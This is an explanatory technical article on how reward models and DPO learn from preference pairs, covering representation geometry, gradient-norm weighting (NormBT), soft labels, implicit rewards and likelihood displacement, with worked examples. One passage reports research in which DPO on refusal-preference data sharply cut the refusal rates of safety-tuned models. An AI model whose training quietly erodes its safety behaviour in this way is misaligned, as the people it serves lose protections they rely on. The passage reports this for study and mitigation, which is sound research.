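A linear head can express the same rewards on either backbone, since halving the weight on length undoes the doubling. The two reward models differ only in what they learn from a given pair. Multiplying a feature by $s$ multiplies its contribution to the inner product by $s^2$, because the feature is scaled in both difference vectors. In this example, length outweighs kindness when $s$ exceeds about 1.41.

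The gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the two replies' values for that feature, whatever the labeler's reason for the choice. If the labeler chose the reply for its kindness but the backbone encodes length on a larger scale, the step mostly increases the reward for length.

The choice of optimiser can reduce this effect. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so a feature's contribution grows with $s$ instead of $s^2$. With the doubled length feature, the contributions of kindness and length would then cancel, and the unseen margin would not change.

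Some dimensions of real representations have much larger values than others. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between tokens in several language models. Their effect on reward models is less clear, because a dimension with a large but nearly constant value raises the cosine similarity between all texts yet nearly cancels in every difference vector. Only a dimension that varies a lot between chosen and rejected responses could dominate what the head learns, and cosine similarities alone don't show whether the rogue dimensions vary in this way.

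### Geometry and wording

The words of a response affect the change in its reward only through its hidden representation. Representations matter only through their inner products, which depend on their lengths and the angles between them, and the pretrained language model determines both. If the model places a paraphrase close to the original response, a step that raises the reward of one will raise the reward of the other by a similar amount, even if they have no words in common. The rewards of two responses that share most of their words can also change in opposite directions.

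Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained explicit reward models to prefer agreement. When they replaced the responses with paraphrases in different words, the reward models still ranked every pair correctly. The formula predicts this result if the backbone groups the responses by meaning, but the experiment isn't a direct test of the formula because they trained the backbones as well as the heads.

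However, agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart. On ordinary chat data, the explicit reward models' average accuracy fell from about 75% to 67% when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. The geometry therefore seems to reflect wording and language to some extent, as well as meaning.

If geometry determines what a reward model learns from a pair, reward models built on different backbones should learn different things from the same data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found differences of this kind between reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement,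 such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

The training data of these existing reward models could have caused the difference, so the researchers trained their own, using the same 77,000 preference pairs and the same settings for both backbones. The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. The pretrained language models already showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to these words, which suggests that the difference began before preference training.

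This supports the view that the backbone shapes what a reward model learns, but it does not isolate the effect of geometry. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the backbone, so the hidden representations were not frozen. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs or more narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models, but those built on Qwen still differed from both.

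They also examined two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, with an extra loss term to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text. Those models still had a large gap. The extra term may have kept the hidden representations closer to their pretrained state, which could explain the gap, but they say more targeted experiments are needed to establish this.

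## Why do some preference pairs change the model more than others?

The length of a gradient step on one pair is the learning rate times the length of the loss gradient, called the gradient norm. The gradient norm is a product of two factors:

$$\|\nabla \ell\| = g\,\|\nabla m\|.$$

The error factor $g$ depends on how well the reward model already ranks the pair. The length of $\nabla m$ is the margin's sensitivity, which is how fast the margin changes when the weights move in the direction that changes it most. Two pairs with the same margin have the same $g$, but they can produce steps of very different lengths because their sensitivities can differ.

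The size of the step in the weights depends on sensitivity as well as on the error. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, describes the size of the Bradley–Terry gradient as directly proportional to the error, which is correct for the slope of the loss with respect to the rewards.

### Distance and the linear head

With a linear head on a frozen backbone, the gradient of the margin is the difference vector $d_A$. Its length is the representation distance $D_A = \|h_{a^+} - h_{a^-}\|$, so a step moves the head by $\eta\, g\, D_A$. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) derived this gradient norm for the head in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs with a learning rate of 0.1.

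| | Distant pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | −1 |
| Error factor | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| Representation distance | 4 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gain in the pair's own margin | 0.191 | 0.018 |

The distant pair moves the head further, even though the reward model already ranks it correctly and misranks the close one. Its own margin also grows about ten times as much as the close pair's, because that gain is $\eta\, g\, D_A^2$. Distance is squared because it affects both how far the head moves and how much that movement changes the margin. Correcting the close pair's ranking would take about 65 steps on that pair alone, compared with one step for a pair with the same margin of −1 but a distance of 4.

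A gradient step on one pair changes an unseen pair's margin in proportion to the inner product of the two pairs' difference vectors. Doubling the length of the training pair's difference vector therefore doubles the step's effect on other pairs but quadruples its effect on the training pair itself.

A margin of −1 at a distance of 0.5 requires a head of length at least 2, and real heads may be shorter. When Hong and colleagues trained reward models on Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 backbones of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the heads stayed close to their initial length of 1. With a head of length 1, the close pair's margin is between −0.5 and 0.5 and its error factor is between 0.38 and 0.62, so its gradient norm is at most 0.31.

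### Measured gradients

Developers usually train the backbone too, so the head's gradient is only part of the total. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured gradient norms for whole reward models. Within groups of preference pairs that had nearly equal margins, and therefore nearly equal error factors, the gradient norm rose with representation distance.

Among the four categories of RewardBench, Reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradient norm and the smallest distances between the representations of their two responses. These distances were much larger for Safety and Chat pairs. A Safety pair may contrast a refusal with a full answer to a harmful request, while one Reasoning pair contains two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number. The programs are identical except that the correct one tests whether `j` is prime and the wrong one tests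 whether `n` is.

RewardBench is a test set, so these measurements show how strongly each kind of pair would move the weights if a model were trained on it, but not how common close pairs are in training data.

### Weighting pairs by distance

Xie and colleagues propose a modified loss, NormBT, that multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by a weight:

$$w_A = \frac{\mu}{D_A + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a moving average of representation distances. After each batch, $\mu$ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. The gradient calculation treats the weight as a constant, so the weight scales a pair's gradient without changing its direction.

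Typical distances shift as the backbone trains, so dividing by the distance alone would also shift the effective learning rate. Putting the moving average $\mu$ in the numerator keeps the weight of a pair at the typical distance near 1.

Suppose $\mu$ is 2.25, the mean distance of the two pairs in the table. The distant pair then has a weight of 0.56 and the close pair has a weight of 4.5, which changes their gradient norms for the head to 0.27 and 1.64. The close pair, which the model misranks, now moves the head about six times as far as the distant pair does, but the distant pair still gains more margin (0.107 against 0.082). Dividing by the distance removes its effect on how far the head moves. Removing its effect on the gain in margin as well would require dividing by the squared distance.

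Xie and colleagues trained reward models built on gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 80,000 pairs from either Unified-Feedback, a large collection of public preference data, or Skywork, a smaller curated dataset. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, first for the plain Bradley–Terry loss and then for NormBT.

| Backbone and data | Reasoning | Average | Categories that fell |
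|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 → 80.71 | 72.25 → 73.57 | Chat-Hard, by 0.55 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 → 76.93 | 75.24 → 76.96 | Chat-Hard, by 0.11 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.46 → 80.71 | 78.63 → 80.12 | None |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.05 → 74.60 | 80.31 → 81.48 | Chat, by 2.23; Safety, by 1.08 |

(The published average of 75.24 for Llama appears to be an error, since the four category scores average 74.70.)

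Reasoning improved in all four settings, as the distance argument predicts. Among RewardBench pairs that only one of the two reward models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was largest where the responses were close together, which the argument also predicts. In a smaller experiment with five random seeds per loss, NormBT improved reasoning by 5.16 points, with a reported uncertainty of 2.13, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

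The moving average $\mu$ was essential. Without it, the Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback averaged 67.78, well below its average with the plain loss, and its reasoning score fell to 65.04. Xie and colleagues attribute this to drift in the distances. If typical distances are well above 1, removing $\mu$ also shrinks every update, so part of the drop could come from a learning rate that was too low.

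Some of NormBT's gain may also have little to do with distance. Gradient clipping caps the length of the whole batch's gradient, which leaves the relative weights of the pairs within a batch unchanged, but it raised Gemma's reasoning score from 75.41 to 77.96, nearly half of NormBT's improvement.

NormBT also helped with best-of-N selection. The NormBT model and the plain model each picked the best of up to about 400 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model scored the NormBT model's picks higher. The larger model had trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so this test is not fully independent of the training data.

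### Is distance a good stand-in for sensitivity?

For the head, distance and sensitivity are equal. For the backbone, Xie and colleagues need an assumption. Let $J^+$ and $J^-$ be the Jacobians of the two representations, which are tables of slopes for every entry of $h$ with respect to every backbone weight. The backbone's part of the margin gradient is $(J^+ - J^-)^\top u$. They assume that the difference between the Jacobians is at most a constant $L$ times the representation distance. Combining this with the exact result for the head gives

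$$D_A \;\le\; \|\nabla m(A)\| \;\le\; D_A\sqrt{1 + L^2\|u\|^2}.$$

The lower bound needs no assumption, because the head alone contributes a gradient of length $D_A$. The upper bound depends on $L$, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that $L$ is small. If $L\|u\|$ were 10, a pair at distance 0.5 could have a sensitivity anywhere from 0.5 to about 5, and a pair at distance 4 anywhere from 4 to about 40. These ranges overlap, so the pair at distance 0.5 could be more sensitive than the pair at distance 4. Xie and colleagues treat sensitivity as proportional to distance, which does not follow from an upper bound.

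The measurements support the approximation better than the derivation does. The correlation between distance and full sensitivity was 0.928 for Gemma. For Llama, the correlation was 0.682 at the start of training, when distance accounted for less than half of the variance in sensitivity, and 0.932 after some training.

Even where the approximation is accurate, it may be right for distance to influence the size of an update, because the gradient correctly measures how much the loss would fall. Moving the head by one unit can raise the distant pair's margin by 4 and the close pair's by only 0.5, so plain gradient descent favours the change that lowers the loss faster. Xie and colleagues call this effect a bias because they think prediction error should determine the size of an update. NormBT changes the objective by counting errors on close pairs more heavily. Whether that is an improvement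 depends on what the close pairs contain.

A close pair may contain a decisive error that barely changes the backbone's representation, like the wrong variable in the prime-factor program. Or its two responses may be nearly identical, so the labeler had little reason to prefer either. If the label is wrong, a weak update does less harm. The close pair in the first table could be mislabelled but ranked sensibly by the reward model, in which case NormBT would multiply a harmful update by 4.5.

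Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They removed pairs with identical ratings and argue that most of the remaining close pairs are informative, but warn that noisier datasets may need more care. Distance and error factor alone can't distinguish pairs that differ by a subtle error from pairs that are mislabeled.

These experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where a larger gradient produces a proportionally larger step. With Adam, the step size depends much less on the gradient's overall scale. Distant pairs would still contribute more to each batch's average gradient, but NormBT's benefit could differ.

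### Margins and soft labels change the error factor

Several other modifications replace $g$ with another multiplier and leave sensitivity unchanged. The next table shows the head's gradient for the same two pairs under each modification. The added margin $\tau$ is the difference between the two responses' ratings, set here to 2 for both pairs, and the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Loss | Multiplier of $\nabla m$ | Norm, distant pair | Norm, close pair |
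|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | $g$ | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Margin inside the sigmoid | $\sigma(\tau - m)$ | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| Margin as a weight | $\tau g$ | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Label smoothing | $g - \alpha$ | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| NormBT | $g\mu/D_A$ | 0.27 | 1.64 |

With a margin $\tau$ inside the sigmoid, the error factor falls below one half only when the chosen response wins by more than $\tau$. This mostly strengthens updates for pairs the model already ranks correctly. It can barely strengthen the update for a badly misranked pair, whose error factor is already near its maximum of 1. In the example, it makes the distant pair more dominant. On Unified-Feedback, Xie and colleagues found that putting the margin inside the sigmoid lowered reasoning accuracy for both backbones, while using it as a weight raised accuracy slightly.

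*APLOT* (2025) sets the margin from the similarity of the two responses and the model's current reward difference, so that training concentrates on difficult pairs. Similarity therefore has some effect on the error factor, but the factor still cannot exceed 1. Raising it from 0.731 to 1 for the close pair would increase that pair's gradient norm by only 37%, while the distant pair's responses are eight times as far apart. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also adds a term inside the sigmoid, based on how well each response matches the intention of the prompt.

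Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability $1 - \alpha$. This subtracts $\alpha$ from every pair's multiplier, which removes 84% of the distant pair's update but only 14% of the close pair's. For a pair with a margin of 4, the multiplier changes from 0.018 to −0.082, so the step becomes larger and lowers the margin. Xie and colleagues instead describe smoothing as weakening all updates uniformly, and suggest that this harms close pairs, whose gradients are already small.

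The evidence on label smoothing is also mixed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it lowered Gemma's reasoning score from 75.41 to 72.28 but raised Llama's from 71.70 to 72.52. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), it raised reasoning from 59.3 to 72.4 on one small Gemma backbone and from 53.0 to 74.6 on another. Xie and colleagues also got good results from combining it with NormBT, with a reasoning score of 80.96. This is consistent with the two methods changing different factors.

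Soft labels can also vary from pair to pair. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* that changing a pair's label changes the loss gradient by the size of the label change multiplied by the gradient of that pair's margin. The same set of labels can therefore have a different effect when assigned to different pairs. They trained 60 reward models with five losses, including NormBT, and compared soft labels on their original pairs with the same labels shuffled among pairs.

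Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of models trained on ordinary labels, but margins shrank. With the plain loss, margins on unseen pairs averaged about 90% of their size under ordinary labels when the soft labels stayed on their original pairs, and 82% when the soft labels were shuffled. With NormBT, they averaged 92% and 86%. Keeping the soft labels on their original pairs therefore affected the size of the margins much more than the accuracy of the rankings.

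### A penalty on the average reward

Hong and colleagues were also concerned with representation distance, but from another direction. They observed that distances grow during training with the Bradley–Terry loss, and argued that widely varying representation lengths make reward models overconfident and less accurate on new data. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

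$$\lambda\,\bar r^{\,2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of all responses in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It changes neither the error factor nor the sensitivity of any pair at the current weights. It adds a separate gradient that pushes the average reward towards zero.

Their explanation of how this limits extreme rewards uses the gradient of a different penalty. The gradient they give is proportional to each response's own reward, which would penalise outliers directly, but it belongs to a penalty on the average squared reward. The penalty they define has the same slope for every reward in the batch. If a batch contains only the rewards 10 and −10, the average is zero and so is the penalty. Any effect on the spread of rewards must therefore be indirect.

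Their experiments nevertheless found less variation in representation lengths and better agreement with a reference reward model, including on unseen prompts and on responses from unseen language models. They also used RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, to test models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The model with the strongest penalty was more accurate than the plain-loss model on hard pairs (55.7% against 47.8%) but less accurate on easy pairs (81.9% against 88.4%). Overall accuracy was almost the same (70.0% against 70.1%). The plain-loss model was an existing public one, so differences in training may have contributed.

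The benefit has not carried over consistently to other settings. When Xie and colleagues added the penalty to their Gemma model, its RewardBench average changed by at most 0.02 points and its reasoning score fell from 75.41 to 74.40. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a related penalty, on the sum of each pair's two rewards, in a model for text and images but left it out of the final training recipe.

NormBT led to the same trade-off on a smaller scale on RM-Bench. It raised accuracy on hard pairs from 29.49% to 32.46% and lowered it on easy pairs from 84.59% to 83.81%. Overall accuracy rose by about one point.

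## How does the result differ when the reward comes from token probabilities?

An implicit reward model has no linear head, so a training step can change its reward only by changing the language model's next-token probabilities. If the backbone is frozen, only the unembedding matrix is trained. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the inner product of its row with the hidden representation. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

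Razin and colleagues derive the first-order change in a reward computed from token probabilities. This change depends on hidden representations, as it does in an explicit reward model, but also on which tokens the responses contain.

### The formula for an implicit reward model

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Let $b_k$ be the $k$-th token of response $b$, let $h_{b,k}$ be the hidden representation of the prompt and all tokens before $b_k$, and let $p_{b,k}$ be the vector of next-token probabilities at that point. The reference model stays fixed, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Raising the logit of $b_k$ raises its log-probability, but raising any logit also increases the sum that softmax divides by. The gradient of the reward with respect to the unembedding matrix is therefore

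$$\nabla r(b) = \beta \sum_k \big(e_{b_k} - p_{b,k}\big)\, h_{b,k}^\top,$$

where $e_{b_k}$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for token $b_k$ and zeros elsewhere.

The tangent kernel multiplies two such sums, so it has one term for every combination of a position in one response and a position in the other. Inserting it in the general formula gives

$$\Delta r(b) = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(a^+)\,\langle h_{b,k}, h_{a^+,l}\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(a^-)\,\langle h_{b,k}, h_{a^-,l}\rangle\Big] + O(\eta^2).$$

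For a training response $v$, which is either $a^+$ or $a^-$, the coefficient is

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[b_k = v_l] - p_{v,l}(b_k) - p_{b,k}(v_l) + \langle p_{b,k}, p_{v,l}\rangle.$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token at the other token's position, and the last measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

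A response of 200 tokens and a training response of 300 tokens produce 60,000 terms, whereas an explicit reward model has a single inner product. Each coefficient lies between −2 and 2 and is never negative when the two tokens match. When they differ, it tends to be negative if each token was likely in the other's position, as synonyms often are. But it can also be positive. For example, it is about 0.72 if the model gives a third token a probability of 0.9 in both positions and each of the two actual tokens 0.05.

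### A case with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "good", "fine" and "bad", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Every response is a single token, and every context has the same hidden representation, a vector of length 1. In the training pair, "good" is chosen and "bad" is rejected.

The overlap term is $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42$. For the unseen token "fine", the coefficient against "good" is $0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.42 = -0.48$, and against "bad" it is $0 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.42 = -0.08$.

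| Token | Coefficient against "good" | Coefficient against "bad" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (chosen) | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| fine (unseen) | −0.48 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| bad (rejected) | −0.18 | 1.22 | −1.40 |

The change in reward is the last column times $\eta g \beta^2$, and the change in log-probability is the last column times $\eta g \beta$. The log-probability of "fine" falls by $0.40\,\eta g \beta$, even if "fine" means the same as "good" to every labeler.

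The step raises the logit of "good", lowers the logit of "bad" by the same amount, and leaves the logit of "fine" unchanged. Because "good" has a probability of 0.5 and "bad" only 0.1, the sum in the softmax grows, and every other token loses probability. Each unseen token's log-probability falls by $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.40$ times the size of the logit change, regardless of the token's meaning or probability. If the rejected token had been more probable than the chosen one, every unseen token would have gained probability instead, including antonyms of the chosen token.

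The implicit rewards of two unseen tokens therefore change by the same amount, so the margin between them does not change. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training when representations are fixed and all training responses are single tokens. The implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens then stays at 0.5.

Unlike the formula for a linear head, this one is only approximate even with a frozen backbone, because the softmax is nonlinear. With $\eta = 0.1$, $g = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a change of −0.0200 in the log-probability of "fine", while the true change is −0.0205.

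### Why an explicit reward model has no such term

An explicit reward model gives the complete responses "good" and "fine" equal rewards whenever they have the same hidden representation. Rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total, so raising one doesn't automatically lower another.

The explicit reward model also uses the representation after the last token of the response, while the implicit one uses the representation before each token. The implicit model uses the token itself only to select a row of the unembedding matrix. For a one-word response, the backbone has therefore processed the prompt but not the response. Even if the backbone represents "good" and "fine" similarly, the reward doesn't use that similarity.

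In longer responses, each hidden representation reflects the tokens before it, so meaning has some influence on an implicit reward. But the coefficients can reverse that influence. If a test response has contexts similar to those of the chosen response but continues them with synonyms, many of its coefficients against the chosen response may be negative, and a step meant to reward their shared meaning can lower the test response's reward. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with paraphrased responses, implicit reward models ranked nearly all pairs incorrectly.

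### Asking the model for a "Yes"

A language model can also act as a reward model by answering a question about the response. The developer appends text such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the prompt and response, and the reward is the probability of the token "Yes". Razin and colleagues call such a model an explicit generative reward model.

Its reward comes from a token probability, so it might seem likely to share the weakness of the implicit reward model. To check, they derive its first-order change, again with a frozen backbone. The training loss here is not the Bradley–Terry loss. It is minus the log-probability of "Yes" after the chosen response, minus the log-probability of "No" after the rejected one. Writing $\hat h$ for the hidden representation after the question and $s_b$ for the probability of "Yes" for response $b$, the result is

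$$\Delta r(b) = \eta\, s_b\, \big[\gamma^+ \langle \hat h_b, \hat h_{a^+}\rangle + \gamma^- \langle \hat h_b, \hat h_{a^-}\rangle\big] + O(\eta^2).$$

The coefficient $\gamma^+$ lies between 0 and 2, and $\gamma^-$ between −2 and 1. Both depend on the model's probabilities after the question, but no term in them compares the tokens of one response with those of another. The model only has to predict "Yes" or "No", and it does so after the backbone has processed the whole response.

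The formula becomes simpler if the model gives all its probability to those two tokens. Working out the coefficients then gives

$$\Delta r(b) \approx 2\,\eta\, s_b(1 - s_b)\,\big[(1 - s_{a^+})\langle \hat h_b, \hat h_{a^+}\rangle - s_{a^-}\langle \hat h_b, \hat h_{a^-}\rangle\big].$$

If every "Yes" probability is one half, the change is $0.25\,\eta\,\langle \hat h_b,\ \hat h_{a^+} - \hat h_{a^-}\rangle$, which has the same form as the result for a linear head. The difference between the "Yes" row and the "No" row of the unembedding matrix acts as the head.

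$\gamma^-$ can have the wrong sign only if the model gives substantial probability to other answers. If it is certain to answer "Maybe" for both responses, for example, $\gamma^-$ is 1, and the gradient step raises the reward of responses that resemble the rejected one. A model that has learned the answer format should rarely give other answers that much probability. In experiments, Razin and colleagues found that generative reward models were more robust to changes of wording than implicit ones, as the formula suggests.

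### Separating similarity from normalisation

In the three-token case, the loss pushed on only two logits, yet all three probabilities changed. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, keep these effects apart by writing the influence of one example on another as a product of the three factors already mentioned: normalisation, similarity and the prediction gap. For a model that predicts a single token, a gradient step on input $x_u$ changes the log-probabilities at another input $x_o$ by

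$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

The residual $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training input. For ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a given token, it is the predicted distribution minus the target distribution.

The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits at the two inputs, and it determines how the update changes the logits at $x_o$. With a frozen backbone, it reduces to the inner product of the two hidden representations, applied to each logit separately.

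The probability term $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change.

In the three-token case, the residual and kernel change the logits of "good", "fine" and "bad" by +1, 0 and −1, in units of $\eta g \beta$. The weighted average of these changes is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, and subtracting it from each gives the table's values of 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4. "Fine" falls only because of the probability term.

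Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label 4 for images of a 9, because the network's gradients for the two digits are similar. The formula for language models has the same structure, but it sums over the tokens of the training response, and the kernel depends on the responses as well as the prompts.

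### Direct preference optimisation

Training an implicit reward model on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers mostly use DPO to improve the language model itself, so they care about the probabilities as well as the ranking.

The reward formula comes from maximizing a language model's average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence (a measure of how far its distribution has moved) from the reference model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) restates the known solution, in which the best model multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward $r$ gives the implicit reward plus the prompt-only term that cancels out of every margin. DPO therefore adjusts the language model directly,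 without training a separate reward model.

Several groups have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, with the rejected responses' probabilities falling faster. The margin can therefore grow even as the chosen response becomes less likely.

Ren and Sutherland tracked response probabilities during DPO in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's public preference data. For 500 of these pairs, they also measured the probabilities of responses outside the training data, such as rephrasings. The chosen responses became less likely while the margin kept growing. Rephrasings of the chosen responses lost probability faster than the originals, and rephrasings of the rejected responses lost it faster still. The kernel predicts this difference between the two kinds of rephrasings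 if rephrasings have gradients similar to the originals'.

If the chosen response, the rejected response and all their rephrasings become less likely, some other responses must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland explain this by a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training pushes down an unlikely token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a step targets only the third, to lower its probability. The residual raises the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, and the probability term then subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. The log-probabilities change by about +0.10, −0.72 and −1.78 (times the usual factor). The second token's probability falls sharply although the step did not target it, and the most probable token gains all the probability the other two lose.

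This example leaves out the chosen response, whose residual pushes in the opposite direction. Wherever the two responses share a context, the parts of their residuals proportional to the probabilities cancel exactly, so the squeeze can appear only after the responses diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes are present.

Their measurements fit the explanation. At each position of the chosen responses, they recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model currently ranked highest. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight DPO epochs (passes through the data). The distributions therefore became more sharply peaked, but the highest-ranked token could change during training, so the same tokens did not necessarily gain throughout.

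Their remedy is a better test. If pushing down unlikely responses causes the trouble, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should help. They first fine-tuned on both responses of each pair instead of only the chosen one. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard one before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude 3 as judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%. After six epochs, the win rates fell to 67% and 54%.

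### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Under the frozen-backbone formula, displacement cannot occur when a model trains on one pair of single-token responses, because the chosen token's log-probability changes by a positive factor times $1 - p(a^+) + p(a^-)$, which is never negative. Yet Razin and colleagues found displacement in this same setting when they trained whole models. They explain this by treating the hidden representations as trainable too. A step then moves the hidden representation towards the chosen token's row of the unembedding matrix and away from the rejected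 token's row, so any token whose row points in the direction of the chosen row minus the rejected row gains probability.

Suppose "No" has the row $(5,\ 1)$, "Never" has $(10,\ 0)$ and "Yes" has $(-5,\ 0)$, where the first entry measures how negative a token's meaning is. With a hidden representation of $(0,\ 2.08)$, their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model trains on a pair where "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected. The table gives the first-order changes in log-probability, in units of $\eta g \beta$.

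| Token | Representation frozen | Representation also trained |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| Never (rejected) | −7.4 | −35.7 |
| Yes (unseen) | −3.0 | +43.7 |

"No" minus "Never" is $(-5,\ 1)$, which points away from negative answers and so towards "Yes". The margin grows by 34.7 units, so the step succeeds by the loss's measure, but the implicit reward of "Yes" rises far more than that of "No".

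Each experiment trained a model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This displacement was benign because the probability went to other spellings of "Yes", such as "yes".

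### Which pairs cause displacement

With longer responses, displacement can occur even if the backbone is frozen. In the three-token example, suppose the chosen response is "good" and the rejected one is "good good", ignoring the token that ends a response. The chosen response's coefficient is 0.42 against itself and 0.84 in total against the rejected response, so its log-probability falls by 0.42 units. The rejected response's log-probability falls by 0.84 units, so the margin still grows.

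Razin and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for real pairs. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the hidden representations before each token of the chosen response, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \|S^+\|^2.$$

Apart from scale factors, this score is the negative of the frozen-backbone change in the chosen response's reward, with every coefficient $\rho$ set to 1. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen response will become less probable. Setting every coefficient to 1 ignores how the coefficients depend on the tokens. Razin and colleagues justify this by observing that the coefficients within a training pair are mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined.

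The CHES score was tested by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the ranking by that score. In every model, the higher the group's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. Neither the similarity of the chosen and rejected texts nor the inner product of their final hidden representations predicted the fall. An explicit reward model computes its rewards from those final representations, so a measure of closeness that works for one kind of reward model may be useless for the other.

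In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden representations of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most unsafe requests, had them write two responses to each request, and labeled refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO on this data reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen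 response's probability. However, keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the drop back, so this method leaves most of the data unused.

### A model that only counts words

Fisch and colleagues show how far displacement can go in a unigram model, which is simple enough to trace the whole process. The model has one weight per word and ignores word order and context. For two responses of equal length, the DPO gradient on each word's weight is proportional to the difference in how often that word occurs in the two responses, so words that occur equally often in both get no update.

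Suppose the vocabulary is "tea", "with", "milk" and "salt", and all weights start at zero. The chosen response is "tea with milk" and the rejected one is "tea with salt". Every step raises the weight of "milk" and lowers the weight of "salt" by the same amount. The table shows the probabilities of three responses as the total change $t$ grows.

| Total change $t$ | "tea with milk" | "tea with salt" | "milk milk milk" |
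|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.004% | under 0.001% | 96% |

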